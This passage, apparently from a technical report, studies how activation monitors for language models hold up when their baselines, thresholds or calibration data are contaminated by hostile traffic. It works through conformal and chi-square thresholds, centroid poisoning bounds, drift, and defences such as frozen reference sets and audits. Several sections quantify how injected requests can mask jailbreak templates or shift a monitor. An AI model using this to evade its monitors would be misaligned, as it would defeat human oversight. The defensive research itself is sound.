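with α between 0 and 1 chosen to minimise the expected squared error. It prevents tiny eigenvalues from getting enormous weights, but it hides part of the signal in directions that really are quiet. With α = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, a variance of 0.2 becomes 0.28. Contamination makes this worse, because outliers increase the trace. If 1% of the data lie 1,000 units away, the ordinary average variance rises to 3.4, and the same quiet direction ends up at about 0.52. Shrinking the covariance recovered from the MCM would largely avoid this. *TrajGuard* (2026) combines projection with shrinkage, but it fits separate Gaussians to benign and malicious examples and so needs labelled attacks.

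Separate baselines for each cluster suit traffic with many topics, and each cluster may be much simpler than the traffic as a whole. Using the sparse-autoencoder features most active in each cluster, Chen, Kur and colleagues found that only about 18 to 41 directions, depending on the model, explained 90% of the variance within a typical cluster. In 20 dimensions, even the ordinary covariance matrix doesn't mask the average distant outlier until contamination exceeds 5%. But choosing the features separately for each cluster made detection worse, lowering the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790.

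Clustering also leaves less data for each covariance estimate. Splitting 165,000 safe responses into 50 groups gives about 3,300 per group, too few to invert a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions. Clustering can also concentrate contamination. If an attack template makes up 1% of all traffic and falls into a cluster that holds 2% of normal traffic, it accounts for a third of that cluster.

A compromise is to estimate a separate centre for each group and a single covariance matrix from all the points' deviations from their own group's centre, as the image detectors studied by Müller and Hein do. This uses the full sample to estimate the covariance but assumes that it is the same for every group. In one image model, the variances of individual classes typically differed from the shared variances by about 50%, and scaling the feature vectors to the same length reduced the difference to about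 35%.

Model developers could avoid part of the problem by changing how they train. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work by Park and colleagues, who replaced the standard optimiser and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without the usual activation outliers. An operator who monitors an existing model cannot make that change, and a model trained this way would still process many topics and languages.

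## Can the alarm threshold be trusted when it is set on contaminated scores?

The threshold can be trusted if it depends only on the middle of the score distribution and the rest of that distribution has a known shape. A threshold taken from the highest scores needs no assumption about shape, but outliers can raise it enough to go undetected, even when the detector separates them perfectly from normal data. This can happen once the contamination fraction exceeds the accepted false-alarm rate, so a monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate is vulnerable at 2% contamination.

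### The chi-square quantile

The chi-square threshold is exact only if the monitor knows the true centre and covariance of Gaussian data. When it estimates them from n clean observations with the ordinary formulas, Guillot and colleagues note that the squared distance follows a scaled F distribution instead:

D² ~ [(n + 1)/n] · [d(n − 1)/(n − d)] · F(d, n − d)

This approaches the chi-square distribution as n grows.

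The median covariation matrix (MCM) seems to have no such formula. A robust estimator weights observations unequally, which affects the distribution of the distances. Agostinelli and Greco (2017), in *Weighted likelihood estimation of multivariate location and scatter*, derive a large-sample distribution for their own robust estimator, whose weights all approach 1 on clean data. They add that the result does not hold for M-estimators, whose weights stay unequal however large the sample. The MCM's weights also stay unequal, so the result probably does not extend to it.

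With enough clean Gaussian data, the covariance recovered from the MCM approaches the true one and the chi-square threshold becomes accurate. With less data, small errors in the covariance can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If every recovered variance is 10% too low, as in some of the examples by Giorgi and colleagues, the rate rises from 5% to about 9% in 10 dimensions, and from 1% to 99% in 4,096 dimensions.

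### Matching the median

Guillot and colleagues correct for such errors by rescaling every squared distance so that the median agrees with the chi-square median:

D̃² = D² · χ²_d(0.5) / med

Here med is the median of the distances so far, and χ²_d(0.5) is the chi-square median, which is 9.3 in 10 dimensions and about 4,095 in 4,096. If the estimated covariance is c times the true one, every squared distance is 1/c times its correct value, and so is the median, so c cancels. Rescaling therefore undoes any uniform shrinkage of the spread, including the 65% shrinkage that points at the centre caused in an earlier example.

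The monitor doesn't need to store old distances, because it can update the median with each new one:

medₙ₊₁ = medₙ − γₙ₊₁ (1[D²ₙ₊₁ ≤ medₙ] − 0.5)

The term 1[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate rises by γₙ/2 when the new distance is above it and falls by γₙ/2 otherwise. The constant c in the step length γₙ = c/n^α must again suit the data. With c = 1 and α = 3/4, a million observations can move the estimate by at most about 63. In 4,096 dimensions that is less than the ordinary scatter of clean scores, so a poor starting value would persist.

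Contamination shifts the median only slightly. Suppose a fraction ε of the data are outliers that all score above the median. The half of the scores below the median then come entirely from inliers, which make up 1 − ε of the data. The median therefore sits at the

0.5 / (1 − ε)

quantile of the inlier scores instead of at their 0.5 quantile. Because med is too large, the rescaled distances are too small and the effective threshold rises. In 10 dimensions with a nominal rate of 5%, false alarms fall to 4.2% at 5% contamination, 2.0% at 20% and 0.5% at 35%. This matches what Guillot and colleagues observed with shifted outliers, where the detection rule became stricter as contamination grew.

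Outliers that score below the median have the opposite effect. If they make up 20% of the data, the false-alarm rate in the same example rises to about 11%.

The correction adjusts only the overall scale of the distances. It cannot repair a variance that outliers have inflated in a single direction, because that direction contributes only one of the 4,096 terms in a normal score. It also assumes that the tail of the scores follows a chi-square distribution, so it would hardly reduce the extra false alarms caused by varying activation lengths, which widen the distribution of scores without moving its median much.

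### Ranking a new score among old ones

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that give statistical guarantees for any scoring model, avoids assumptions about the tail. The operator sets aside n normal observations that played no part in fitting the baseline and computes their scores. These are the calibration scores. A new observation with score s then gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1),

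and the monitor flags it if p is at most α, the accepted false-alarm rate. This is the same as flagging scores above the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest calibration score, where ⌈·⌉ means rounding up.

If the new observation is normal and the order of the observations carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores. This holds even when activation lengths vary or the covariance estimate is noisy, although both can make detection worse.

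With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 scores before it can flag anything. The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the actual rate for any one set can be higher or lower. With 1,000 scores, it typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points, according to a formula in Araz and Spannowsky (2026), *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*.

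### Masking through the threshold

The calibration scores may themselves be contaminated. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, consider n₀ inliers and n₁ outliers in the calibration set. Their Lemma 2.2 bounds the chance that the monitor flags a new inlier:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q̂)])

Q̂ is the threshold, and F̂₁(Q̂) is the share of calibration outliers that score at or below it. If this share is less than 1 − α on average, the false-alarm rate stays below α. This is usually so because a useful detector scores outliers higher than inliers.

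Suppose the calibration set contains 950 inliers and 50 outliers, every outlier scores above every inlier, and α is 2%. The threshold is the 981st smallest score. The inliers occupy the first 950 places, so the threshold is the 31st smallest outlier score. The share F̂₁(Q̂) is 31/50, or 0.62, and the lemma gives

0.02 − (50/951) · (0.98 − 0.62) ≈ 0.001.

False alarms are therefore almost absent. But a new outlier from the same source triggers an alarm only if it scores above the 31st lowest of the 50 similar outliers in the calibration data, so it has a 31/51 (61%) chance of being missed. With only the 950 inliers for calibration, the monitor would have caught nearly all such outliers. The baseline works perfectly in this example, so the masking is due to the threshold alone.

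When the calibration set is large and the outliers score above all inliers, the monitor misses a fraction of about 1 − α/ε of the outliers if ε exceeds α. If ε is below α, it misses none, and the false-alarm rate is (α − ε)/(1 − ε). The table compares this monitor with median rescaling for Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions and a nominal rate of 1%. It assumes the outliers score far above the inliers, so the rescaled monitor misses almost none of them.

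| Contamination | False alarms, median rescaling | False alarms, conformal | Outliers missed, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.98% | 0.5% | none |
| 2% | 0.93% | almost none | 50% |
| 5% | 0.83% | almost none | 80% |
| 20% | 0.40% | almost none | 95% |

The same boundary appears under worst-case contamination. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies prediction intervals, but its argument concerns only the quantile of the scores, so it applies here too. As long as ε is below α, the threshold stays between the (1 − α − ε)/(1 − ε) and (1 − α)/(1 − ε) quantiles of the clean scores. Once ε reaches α, outliers can push the threshold up without limit. The breakdown point of a conformal threshold is therefore α, or 1% in this example, compared with 50% for the median.

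The loss is smaller when the scores overlap. In the earlier example with 1% contamination, a shift of 100 and an MCM baseline, the monitor caught 89% of outliers with the chi-square threshold. With a conformal threshold set on the contaminated scores, it would catch about 77%, and false alarms would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. Median rescaling would leave both figures almost unchanged. A monitor of activations can therefore use a chi-square threshold, which contamination barely affects but which relies on the assumed tail being correct, or a conformal threshold, which works for any tail but loses detections when the scores are contaminated.

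### Removing outliers from the calibration scores

Bashari and colleagues show that deleting the highest calibration scores, which they call Naive-Trim, overcorrects for contamination. It would work perfectly in the example with 950 inliers, because the 50 highest scores all belong to outliers. But real inlier and outlier scores overlap, so trimming also deletes some inlier scores. The remaining inliers then look more typical than new ones will, and the threshold ends up too low. In the extreme case where outliers score no differently from inliers, deleting the top 50 of 1,000 scores would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 7%.

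Their own method, Label-Trim, has people check the m highest calibration scores and removes only the confirmed outliers. High-scoring inliers stay in the set, so the tail of the normal scores remains intact. If m is at most α(n + 1), the false-alarm rate has nearly the same bound as in Lemma 2.2. The new bound depends on only the outliers that remain after trimming, and it has an extra term of 1/(n₀ + 1).

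In the worked example, this condition allows 20 labels. All 20 go to outliers, the threshold drops to the 12th smallest outlier score, and the share of missed outliers falls from 61% to 24%. Checking 32 scores would catch practically all the outliers, though the theorem does not cover that many.

Bashari and colleagues tested these methods on three tabular datasets and six image datasets. In the image experiments, the calibration set held 3,000 images and Label-Trim could use at most 50 labels. The table gives averages over the six image datasets at 5% contamination and a target rate of 2%. Detection is shown relative to the result with the untreated calibration set.

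| Calibration set | False alarms | Relative detection |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, untreated | 0.9% | 1.00 |
| Naive-Trim | 4.4% | 2.45 |
| Label-Trim | 1.4% | 1.38 |
| Inliers only | 2.0% | 1.67 |

Naive-Trim detects the most outliers only because its false-alarm rate is more than twice the target. When the outliers were photographs of house numbers, the threshold set on untreated data detected 25% of them, compared with about 37% for Label-Trim and about 46% for the threshold set on clean data. All the methods used the same detector, which Bashari and colleagues had trained on equally contaminated data, so the differences reflect masking through the threshold and not any masking in the baseline.

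Contamination mattered much less when it was below the target rate. At 1% contamination and a target of 2%, a threshold based on the clean set detected only about 10% more anomalies than one based on the untreated set. Labeling the highest scores also helped more than labeling a random sample. With 50 randomly chosen examples and a target of 1%, the clean set was too small for the threshold to flag anything.

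An operator could apply Label-Trim to activations by drawing 3,000 requests at random and checking the 30 with the highest scores, the most the theorem allows at a 1% target. But reviewers would miss outliers that a contaminated baseline has already masked, because those outliers score like normal requests. For the same reason, they hardly affect the threshold, and correcting it does not expose them.

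### Why adversarial contamination is excluded

Bashari and colleagues limit their claim to non-adversarial outliers, because an attacker could add calibration points with unusually low scores, which would lower the threshold and push the false alarm rate above α. Araz and Spannowsky exclude the same case from their version of the result. In their proof, they replace some clean calibration scores with higher ones. This cannot reduce the number of calibration scores above a new score, so no p-value can fall. The argument fails if the replacements are lower, which can also happen when contamination has distorted the scoring model.

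If the attacker can only add points, the increase in false alarms is small. Even if every outlier scores below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is at most about α/(1 − ε) by Lemma 2.2, which is 2.1% for α = 2% and ε = 5%. An operator who knows an upper limit on ε can compensate by setting the nominal level to α(1 − ε).

An attacker who can alter existing points is more dangerous. Lowering the 50 highest of 1,000 clean scores would raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 7%. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses this kind of threat for classifiers. It assumes an attacker can modify at most k calibration points and makes the prediction sets conservative enough for the worst case. On a live service, though, users can usually add requests but not change other people's.

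Most attackers also aren't trying to cause false alarms. Someone who wants to hide a jailbreak template benefits from high-scoring contamination, the case in which the false-alarm guarantee holds. "Conservative" here means the monitor raises too few alarms, and the lemma does not limit how many attacks it misses.

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) proposes calibrating on separate subsets and taking a majority vote. For an alarm threshold, this does not help if an attacker can place outliers freely. With 1,000 scores and a 2% target, 20 extreme outliers can push a single threshold above all inliers. If the operator splits the scores into 20 subsets of 50, one extreme outlier can do the same to a subset's threshold, so 10 outliers in different subsets can block a majority. Voting would help against a burst of outliers if each subset covered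 a different period, because 50 outliers arriving together would then disable only one or two of the 20 thresholds.

### When the calibration data drift

Conformal p-values also lose their guarantee when normal data change after calibration. In a simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, normal scores grew by 25% and false alarms doubled from 5% to about 10%. The rate fell back to about 4.5% when each calibration score was weighted by how much more common such data had become. If Swahili rose from 1% to 2% of legitimate traffic, each Swahili calibration score would count about twice. The simulation used the exact weights, but an operator would have to estimate them from live traffic. Araz and Spannowsky warn that estimated weights can absorb part of a real anomaly, because an attack in that traffic would increase the weight of the calibration scores most like it.

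Separate thresholds for each language or task would keep common uses from determining the threshold for rare ones. However, contamination can concentrate in one group, as it can with separate baselines. If attacks make up a third of a group's calibration scores and score higher than its normal requests, a threshold that flags the top 1% of those scores misses about 97% of the attacks.

Other monitors adjust the threshold continuously. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) analyses a rule that works like the running median above, but with a constant step η and a target alarm rate α in place of 0.5. Each alarm raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and each observation without an alarm lowers it by ηα. In the long run, the alarm rate equals α for any bounded change in the scores, whether legitimate drift or an attack causes it. A lasting jump of height h produces only about h/η extra alarms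 before the threshold catches up. In simulations with η = 0.05 and a 10% target, the measured alarm rate never exceeded 14% while scores gradually rose by eight standard deviations. A steady alarm rate is therefore not evidence that the threshold still separates attacks from normal use.

Keeping the calibration set fixed prevents new outliers from entering it. Kuang and Xia (2026) do this in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* to detect changes in a whole stream. Reusing the same calibration scores makes successive p-values dependent, so they derive the distribution of each new rank given the earlier ones and base their test on that. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) also compares each score with a fixed reference set, but adds a penalty for the error in estimating the reference distribution. Both methods need an initially clean reference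 set and also treat legitimate changes in use as shifts.

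## What can be guaranteed while the baseline keeps updating?

Hostile traffic can provably move the centre of an updating baseline only a limited distance, provided it remains a small share of recent traffic. There seems to be no proof of a similar limit for a monitor that also updates its covariance matrix and its threshold. The difficulty is that forgetting old data lets a baseline follow drift but also gives recent traffic, hostile or not, more influence over it.

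### A running mean with a fixed radius

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyses a simple monitor that keeps a running mean, flags any point further than a fixed radius r from it, and learns only from the points it accepts. The streaming method of Guillot and colleagues, by contrast, learns from every observation. Kloft and Laskov assume clean starting data and an attacker who knows the monitor's current state and can add data but not change existing data.

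Since the monitor rejects everything beyond r, one accepted point can move a mean of n points by at most about r/n. With unlimited memory, n grows with every accepted point, so each new point counts for less. After n clean points, i hostile ones move the centre by at most

ln(1 + i/n)

radii. Kloft and Laskov credit the first analysis of this case to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. Moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1.7n hostile points, and moving it by three takes 19n.

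But a monitor with unlimited memory hardly responds to drift. If it keeps a fixed window of n points, the limit becomes i/n, which grows without bound as i increases. This holds if the monitor drops the oldest point, and holds on average if it drops a random one. Dropping the point most similar to the new one keeps the window diverse, but in simulations the centre still moved in proportion to i, and in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rules.

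The difference between ln(1 + i/n) and i/n matters only for large movements. In Kloft and Laskov's tests on web traffic, the attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. Moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes at least 0.18n hostile points with a fixed window and 0.20n with unlimited memory. For anomalies this close to the boundary, unlimited memory adds almost no security, and the centre loses the ability to follow drift.

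### When most of the traffic is legitimate

Both limits assume that every new point is hostile. Suppose instead that hostile points make up a fraction ν of the traffic, and that the monitor with a fixed window accepts all legitimate points. Each hostile point pushes the centre away by at most 1/n of a radius. Each legitimate point pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of its current displacement. The two effects balance at a displacement of ν/(1 − ν) radii. Kloft and Laskov prove that after i points of both kinds, the expected displacement is at most

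[1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν).

If 5% of points are hostile (ν = 5%), the centre can move at most 0.053 radii. It can cover 90% of that distance within 2.4 windows of traffic, but an attacker who continues for longer gains almost nothing more, because legitimate traffic keeps pulling the centre back. In a simulation with the same share of hostile points and a window of 100,000, the measured displacement closely followed the formula over 500,000 points.

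In high dimensions, a small fraction of a radius can be several standard deviations. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, a radius that rejects 1% of normal points is 65.6 standard deviations long. The table converts the limits to standard deviations and compares them with the error that distant outliers cause in the geometric median, calculated with the formula derived earlier. The last column gives the false-alarm rate if the centre were displaced by the full limit.

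| Hostile share | Limit in radii | Limit in standard deviations | Error of the geometric median | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 7.3 | 7.2 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 72% |

The running mean and the geometric median are almost equally resistant because both limit how far each point can move the estimate. The running mean rejects distant points, which works only if the initial centre and radius are sound. The geometric median doesn't need a clean start or a radius.

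At 5%, the effect on a monitor that uses plain distance is modest. In the earlier shift example, the average outlier would cross the threshold at a shift of about 18 standard deviations, compared with 15 for a clean baseline.

At 20%, the limit no longer holds. The monitor would reject most legitimate points, and the rejected points would no longer pull the centre back, so it could move further. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the monitor accepts every legitimate point.

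### Halting when false alarms rise

Kloft and Laskov drop that assumption by adding a safeguard. If the monitor starts to reject more than a fraction α of legitimate points, it goes back to a safe earlier state. In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) specify that learning also pauses. The expected displacement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

For ν = 5%, the displacement is at most 0.058 radii if α is 0.5% and 0.074 radii if α is 2%. In the 4,096-dimensional example, where even a clean monitor rejects 1% of normal points, an α of 2% would limit the displacement to about 4.9 standard deviations. The proof also requires legitimate data to be symmetric along the direction of the attack.

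To test the limits, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a German research institute and generated 20 kinds of real attack. They calculated that, depending on the kind of attack, hostile traffic would have to make up 5.5% to 15.2% of the total before the monitor accepted the attack. They also simulated two of the attacks. The one with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The other, with a predicted threshold of 5.5%, failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

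Few attackers could generate 5% of a busy service's traffic, so these thresholds would be reassuring for such a service. However, they do not apply to a monitor that learns a full covariance matrix, where contamination of under 0.5% can mask outliers in 4,096 dimensions. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed partly because attackers could also target a learned radius. The covariance matrix has a similar role, since it sets the monitor's radius in every direction.

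The false-alarm safeguard is also harder to use on live traffic. Kloft and Laskov measured false alarms on a separate set of requests known to be normal, but an operator sees only the total number of alarms. Legitimate drift raises the false-alarm rate too, so the safeguard may stop the monitor from learning just when its baseline is going out of date.

In fact, the theorems assume no drift at all, because the average legitimate point has to stay at the initial centre. The same balance of pushes and pulls suggests what happens otherwise. If the legitimate mean moves steadily by δ with each observation, and the monitor still accepts legitimate points, the expected distance between the centre and the current legitimate mean is at most about

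(νr + nδ) / (1 − ν).

Only the drift term depends on the window length n, so a shorter window follows drift more closely without raising the limit for a constant hostile share. However, a shorter window is more vulnerable to a temporary surge. A client that sends 0.5% of a month's traffic in a single day accounts for about 13% of the traffic in a one-day window.

### Forgetting in the streaming medians

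The streaming geometric median moves by one step of length γ per observation, so k hostile observations can move its current value mₙ by at most the sum of k step lengths. This limit holds no matter how far away the observations are or whether the baseline was clean.

With shrinking steps, late contamination has little effect. For example, a step length of 64/n^0.75 suits activations with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1. After a million observations, each step is about 0.002 long, so 10,000 hostile observations in a row can move mₙ by at most 20 standard deviations. The averaged estimate, which the monitor uses as its centre, moves by about 0.1 during the burst and roughly 0.7 in total, because mₙ takes time to return and its displaced values enter the average. The same slowness prevents the average from following a change in normal use.

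A constant step length makes the median forget. When normal points lie about √d from the centre, the current value mₙ has an effective memory of about

W = √d / γ

observations. A run of k hostile points can then move it by at most kγ, which equals k/W times √d. Since √d is close to the radius in the previous example, this is almost exactly Kloft and Laskov's limit of i/n for a fixed window.

The next table gives the errors for three memory lengths, in standard deviations. These are approximate calculations, not measurements, and they assume Gaussian data with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions and drift of one standard deviation per 100,000 observations.

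| Memory W | Lag behind the drift | Random error | Steady 1% contamination | Burst of 5,000 hostile points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | at most 32 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.65 | at most 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.65 | at most 0.32 |

The best memory length depends on how fast normal use changes and how large a burst the operator expects. Steady contamination causes the same error in all three rows, so forgetting does not remove that error. Forgetting does remove the effect of a burst that has ended, while with shrinking steps the burst stays in the average and fades only as more data arrive.

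The median covariation matrix (MCM) is more sensitive than the geometric median. Its effective memory is about d/γ, so with a memory of 100,000 observations, one hostile point can add about 0.04 to the variance in one direction. A burst of 5,000 hostile points can add up to 205, compared with 41 for a steady 1% of hostile points. With that much extra variance, the average outlier in that direction stays below the threshold unless its shift exceeds about 210. An operator might therefore give the MCM a longer memory than the median. That would be reasonable if measurements showed that the spread of normal activations changes more slowly than their centre.

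### What theory offers under drift and contamination together

Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy (2023), in *Online robust non-stationary estimation*, prove error bounds for a stream with both problems. They use clipped gradient descent, which shortens any update longer than a set limit. The attacker can see all past data and estimates and can choose when to corrupt an observation. Let T be the length of the stream, Φ the total distance that the true value moves, and Λ the number of corrupted observations. For data without heavy tails and steps proportional to T^(−2/3), the sum of the errors over the whole stream grows at most as

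T^(2/3) Φ + T^(5/6) √Φ + T^(2/3) + T^(1/3) Λ,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

For the average error to fall towards zero, the number of corrupted observations, Λ, must stay well below T^(2/3), where T is the length of the stream. This limit is 1% of a stream of a million observations (10,000), but only 0.1% of a stream of a billion. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee against an attacker who sends a constant share of the traffic.

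Some of this error is unavoidable. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy construct cases in which any estimator's total error is at least proportional to Λ times the width of the region where the true value could lie. They also show that steps of length 1/t, the usual choice for stable data, can fail under drift even without contamination. In their example, the true value moves by no more than 2 log T in total, yet the average error never drops below one third. In simulations of mean estimation, longer steps worked better as drift or corruption increased. Choosing the step length without knowing the amount of drift or corruption in advance remains an open problem.

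The theorem may cover the geometric median if the operator confines the estimate to a bounded region. It requires a minimum curvature, and the average distance to the data points meets this requirement in such a region if the data spread in many directions. Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy do not discuss this case, and their experiments cover only means and linear regression.

More recent work points to the same penalty. *Unconstrained robust online convex optimization* considers a learner that receives some corrupted feedback. If the learner knows how large uncorrupted feedback can be, its total loss exceeds that of a fixed alternative by an amount that grows as √T + k, where T is the number of observations and k measures the amount of corruption. A lower bound matches this rate. If k were 1% of a million observations, the corruption term would be 10,000 and the √T term 1,000.

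Other researchers bound the damage for a particular system. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) computes worst-case limits for online learning against an adversary who watches every update and chooses each corrupted point in response. These points must come from a fixed set, a restriction similar to Kloft and Laskov's radius. *Robust Stochastic Optimization via Gradient Quantile Clipping* (2023) limits each update using a quantile of the updates themselves. Its estimates tolerate outliers in the stream and settle into a stable distribution instead of converging to a single value, as expected of any method that keeps adapting.

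An operator can also prepare for a shift in advance. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) use training data that may be partly contaminated to fit a model that should still perform acceptably if future data differ somewhat. For data with bounded covariance, their estimate of the worst-case loss has an error of order √ε, or 0.1 at 1% contamination before constants. This approach might suit a baseline that is refitted occasionally, but it does not track a stream.

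### Why data alone cannot separate drift from contamination

Suppose 60% of recent requests form a new group and 40% resemble the old baseline. Customers may have adopted a new product, in which case the new group is now normal, or an attacker may be flooding the service with the same requests. If the activations are identical in the two cases, any estimator gives the same answer in both, so that answer must be wrong in at least one.

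A robust estimator resolves the ambiguity by treating the majority as normal. This protects the baseline while less than half of the data is contaminated. Once the new points are the majority, the baseline moves towards them, which is correct if they reflect drift but not if they come from an attack. A longer history does not help distinguish the two, because it shows only what used to be normal. Always giving priority to the old data would keep the attack from moving the baseline, but the baseline would then never adapt to the new product. Smaller groups are ambiguous too, as the earlier example of a rare language showed.

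Contamination can also hide a change in the majority of the data. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, study a single variable whose mean jumps at unknown times and whose contamination can take a different form at every moment. If only a limit on the clean data's variance is known, no method can reliably locate jumps smaller than about 2√ε standard deviations, however long the mean stays constant between jumps. That is 0.2 standard deviations at 1% contamination (ε = 0.01) and 0.45 at 5%. They also note that detection may be impossible once ε reaches one half.

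The opposite error, a false change, is also possible. Li and Yu altered some values in a Beijing air pollution record to create an artificial jump. An existing robust method found two changes in the original record but only the artificial one in the altered record. Their own method, which compares robust means of neighbouring stretches of data, found the same two changes in both records.

### A frozen reference beside the updating baseline

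An operator needs information from outside the stream to tell drift from an attack. One source is a fixed set of conversations that people have checked.

Relying only on a frozen baseline can cause false alarms as the data drift. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents an intrusion detection system, warns that drift can push the false-alarm rates of existing detectors to unacceptable levels. It proposes incremental learning rather than endlessly expanding the training data or tightly restricting what users do.

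The two baselines are more useful together, because the requests that the frozen one flags and the updating one accepts are the cases in which drift or masking could have occurred. These requests are good candidates for human review. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, 20 additions to the baseline almost removed Swahili from the alarms. A frozen copy of the original monitor running alongside would still have flagged almost all of the newly accepted conversations.

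An operator can also compare the two centres. In the 4,096-dimensional example, hostile traffic of up to 5% can move the geometric median by at most about 3.4 standard deviations. With 10,000 trusted conversations and an updating memory of 100,000, random error separates the centres by about 0.7. A gap well above 4 would therefore mean that normal use has changed or that hostile traffic exceeds 5%, and either would justify a review. An attack that inflates the variance without moving the centre much would not show up in this comparison, so the operator should compare the spread as well.

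*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives some theoretical support for keeping a trusted sample. It proves that making a poisoning attack effective also makes it detectable by a new statistical test. The result assumes that the data source was clean at some point, so the operator has to save the trusted sample before the attack begins.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail for language models that combines fixed and changing parts. A small classifier labels each prompt safe or unsafe, and a Mahalanobis distance measures how far the prompt lies from both classes in the original training data. Only prompts far from both classes trigger an update of the classifier. This reverses Kloft and Laskov's rule, which learns only from accepted points. The distance test recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, and the guardrail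 needed a median of two updates to reach its best defence against a new attack.

Because the means and covariance come from the original training set, new traffic cannot cause masking by changing them. But a legitimate new kind of request would also trigger an update. The updates also change the network that produces the activations, so the stored means could gradually stop matching the network's activations. The same problem arises whenever a developer updates the monitored model. An operator should therefore keep the trusted conversations and run them through each new version, instead of saving only their mean and covariance.

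### Limits per user, delays and audits

Limiting how many observations each user contributes makes it harder for one person to supply a dangerous share of the baseline. If a baseline has a memory of 100,000 observations and accepts at most ten from each account, reaching 1% takes 100 accounts, whereas without the limit one account could do it with 1,000 requests. The protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts. In *Online Robust Mean Estimation*, Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) study a related setting in which the estimator follows the same sources over time and some of them are hostile. They prove that with further assumptions, mainly that the coordinates are independent, the error need not grow with the length of the stream, but the algorithms that achieve this are too slow for practical use.

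A delay gives the operator time to notice an attack before it affects the baseline. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data for about 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. The operator could also use the delay to remove observations from accounts that have since been banned. The operator cannot simply subtract an observation that a streaming median has already absorbed, because every later update depended on the estimate at the time. They would have to restore a saved copy and repeat the later updates without the hostile data. However, a delay does not lower the limit on displacement, and it leaves the baseline a day behind legitimate drift.

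Audits provide the most direct evidence. *Trident* (2026) describes periodic expert labelling of new samples as the predominant answer to drift in malware detection. Experts often label the samples that look least familiar, and the detector then retrains on them. With a contaminated baseline, this choice has the same weakness as checking the highest scores, because a masked outlier looks familiar and the reviewers may never see it.

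A random sample avoids this problem but needs more labels. If contamination is 1%, reviewers who check 300 randomly chosen observations have a 95% chance of seeing at least one outlier. If it is 0.5%, they need to check about 600 for the same chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every outlier they see and that the contamination is spread evenly over the period. To catch a short burst, the operator would have to sample each batch before using it to update the baseline. A 24-hour delay would make this possible.
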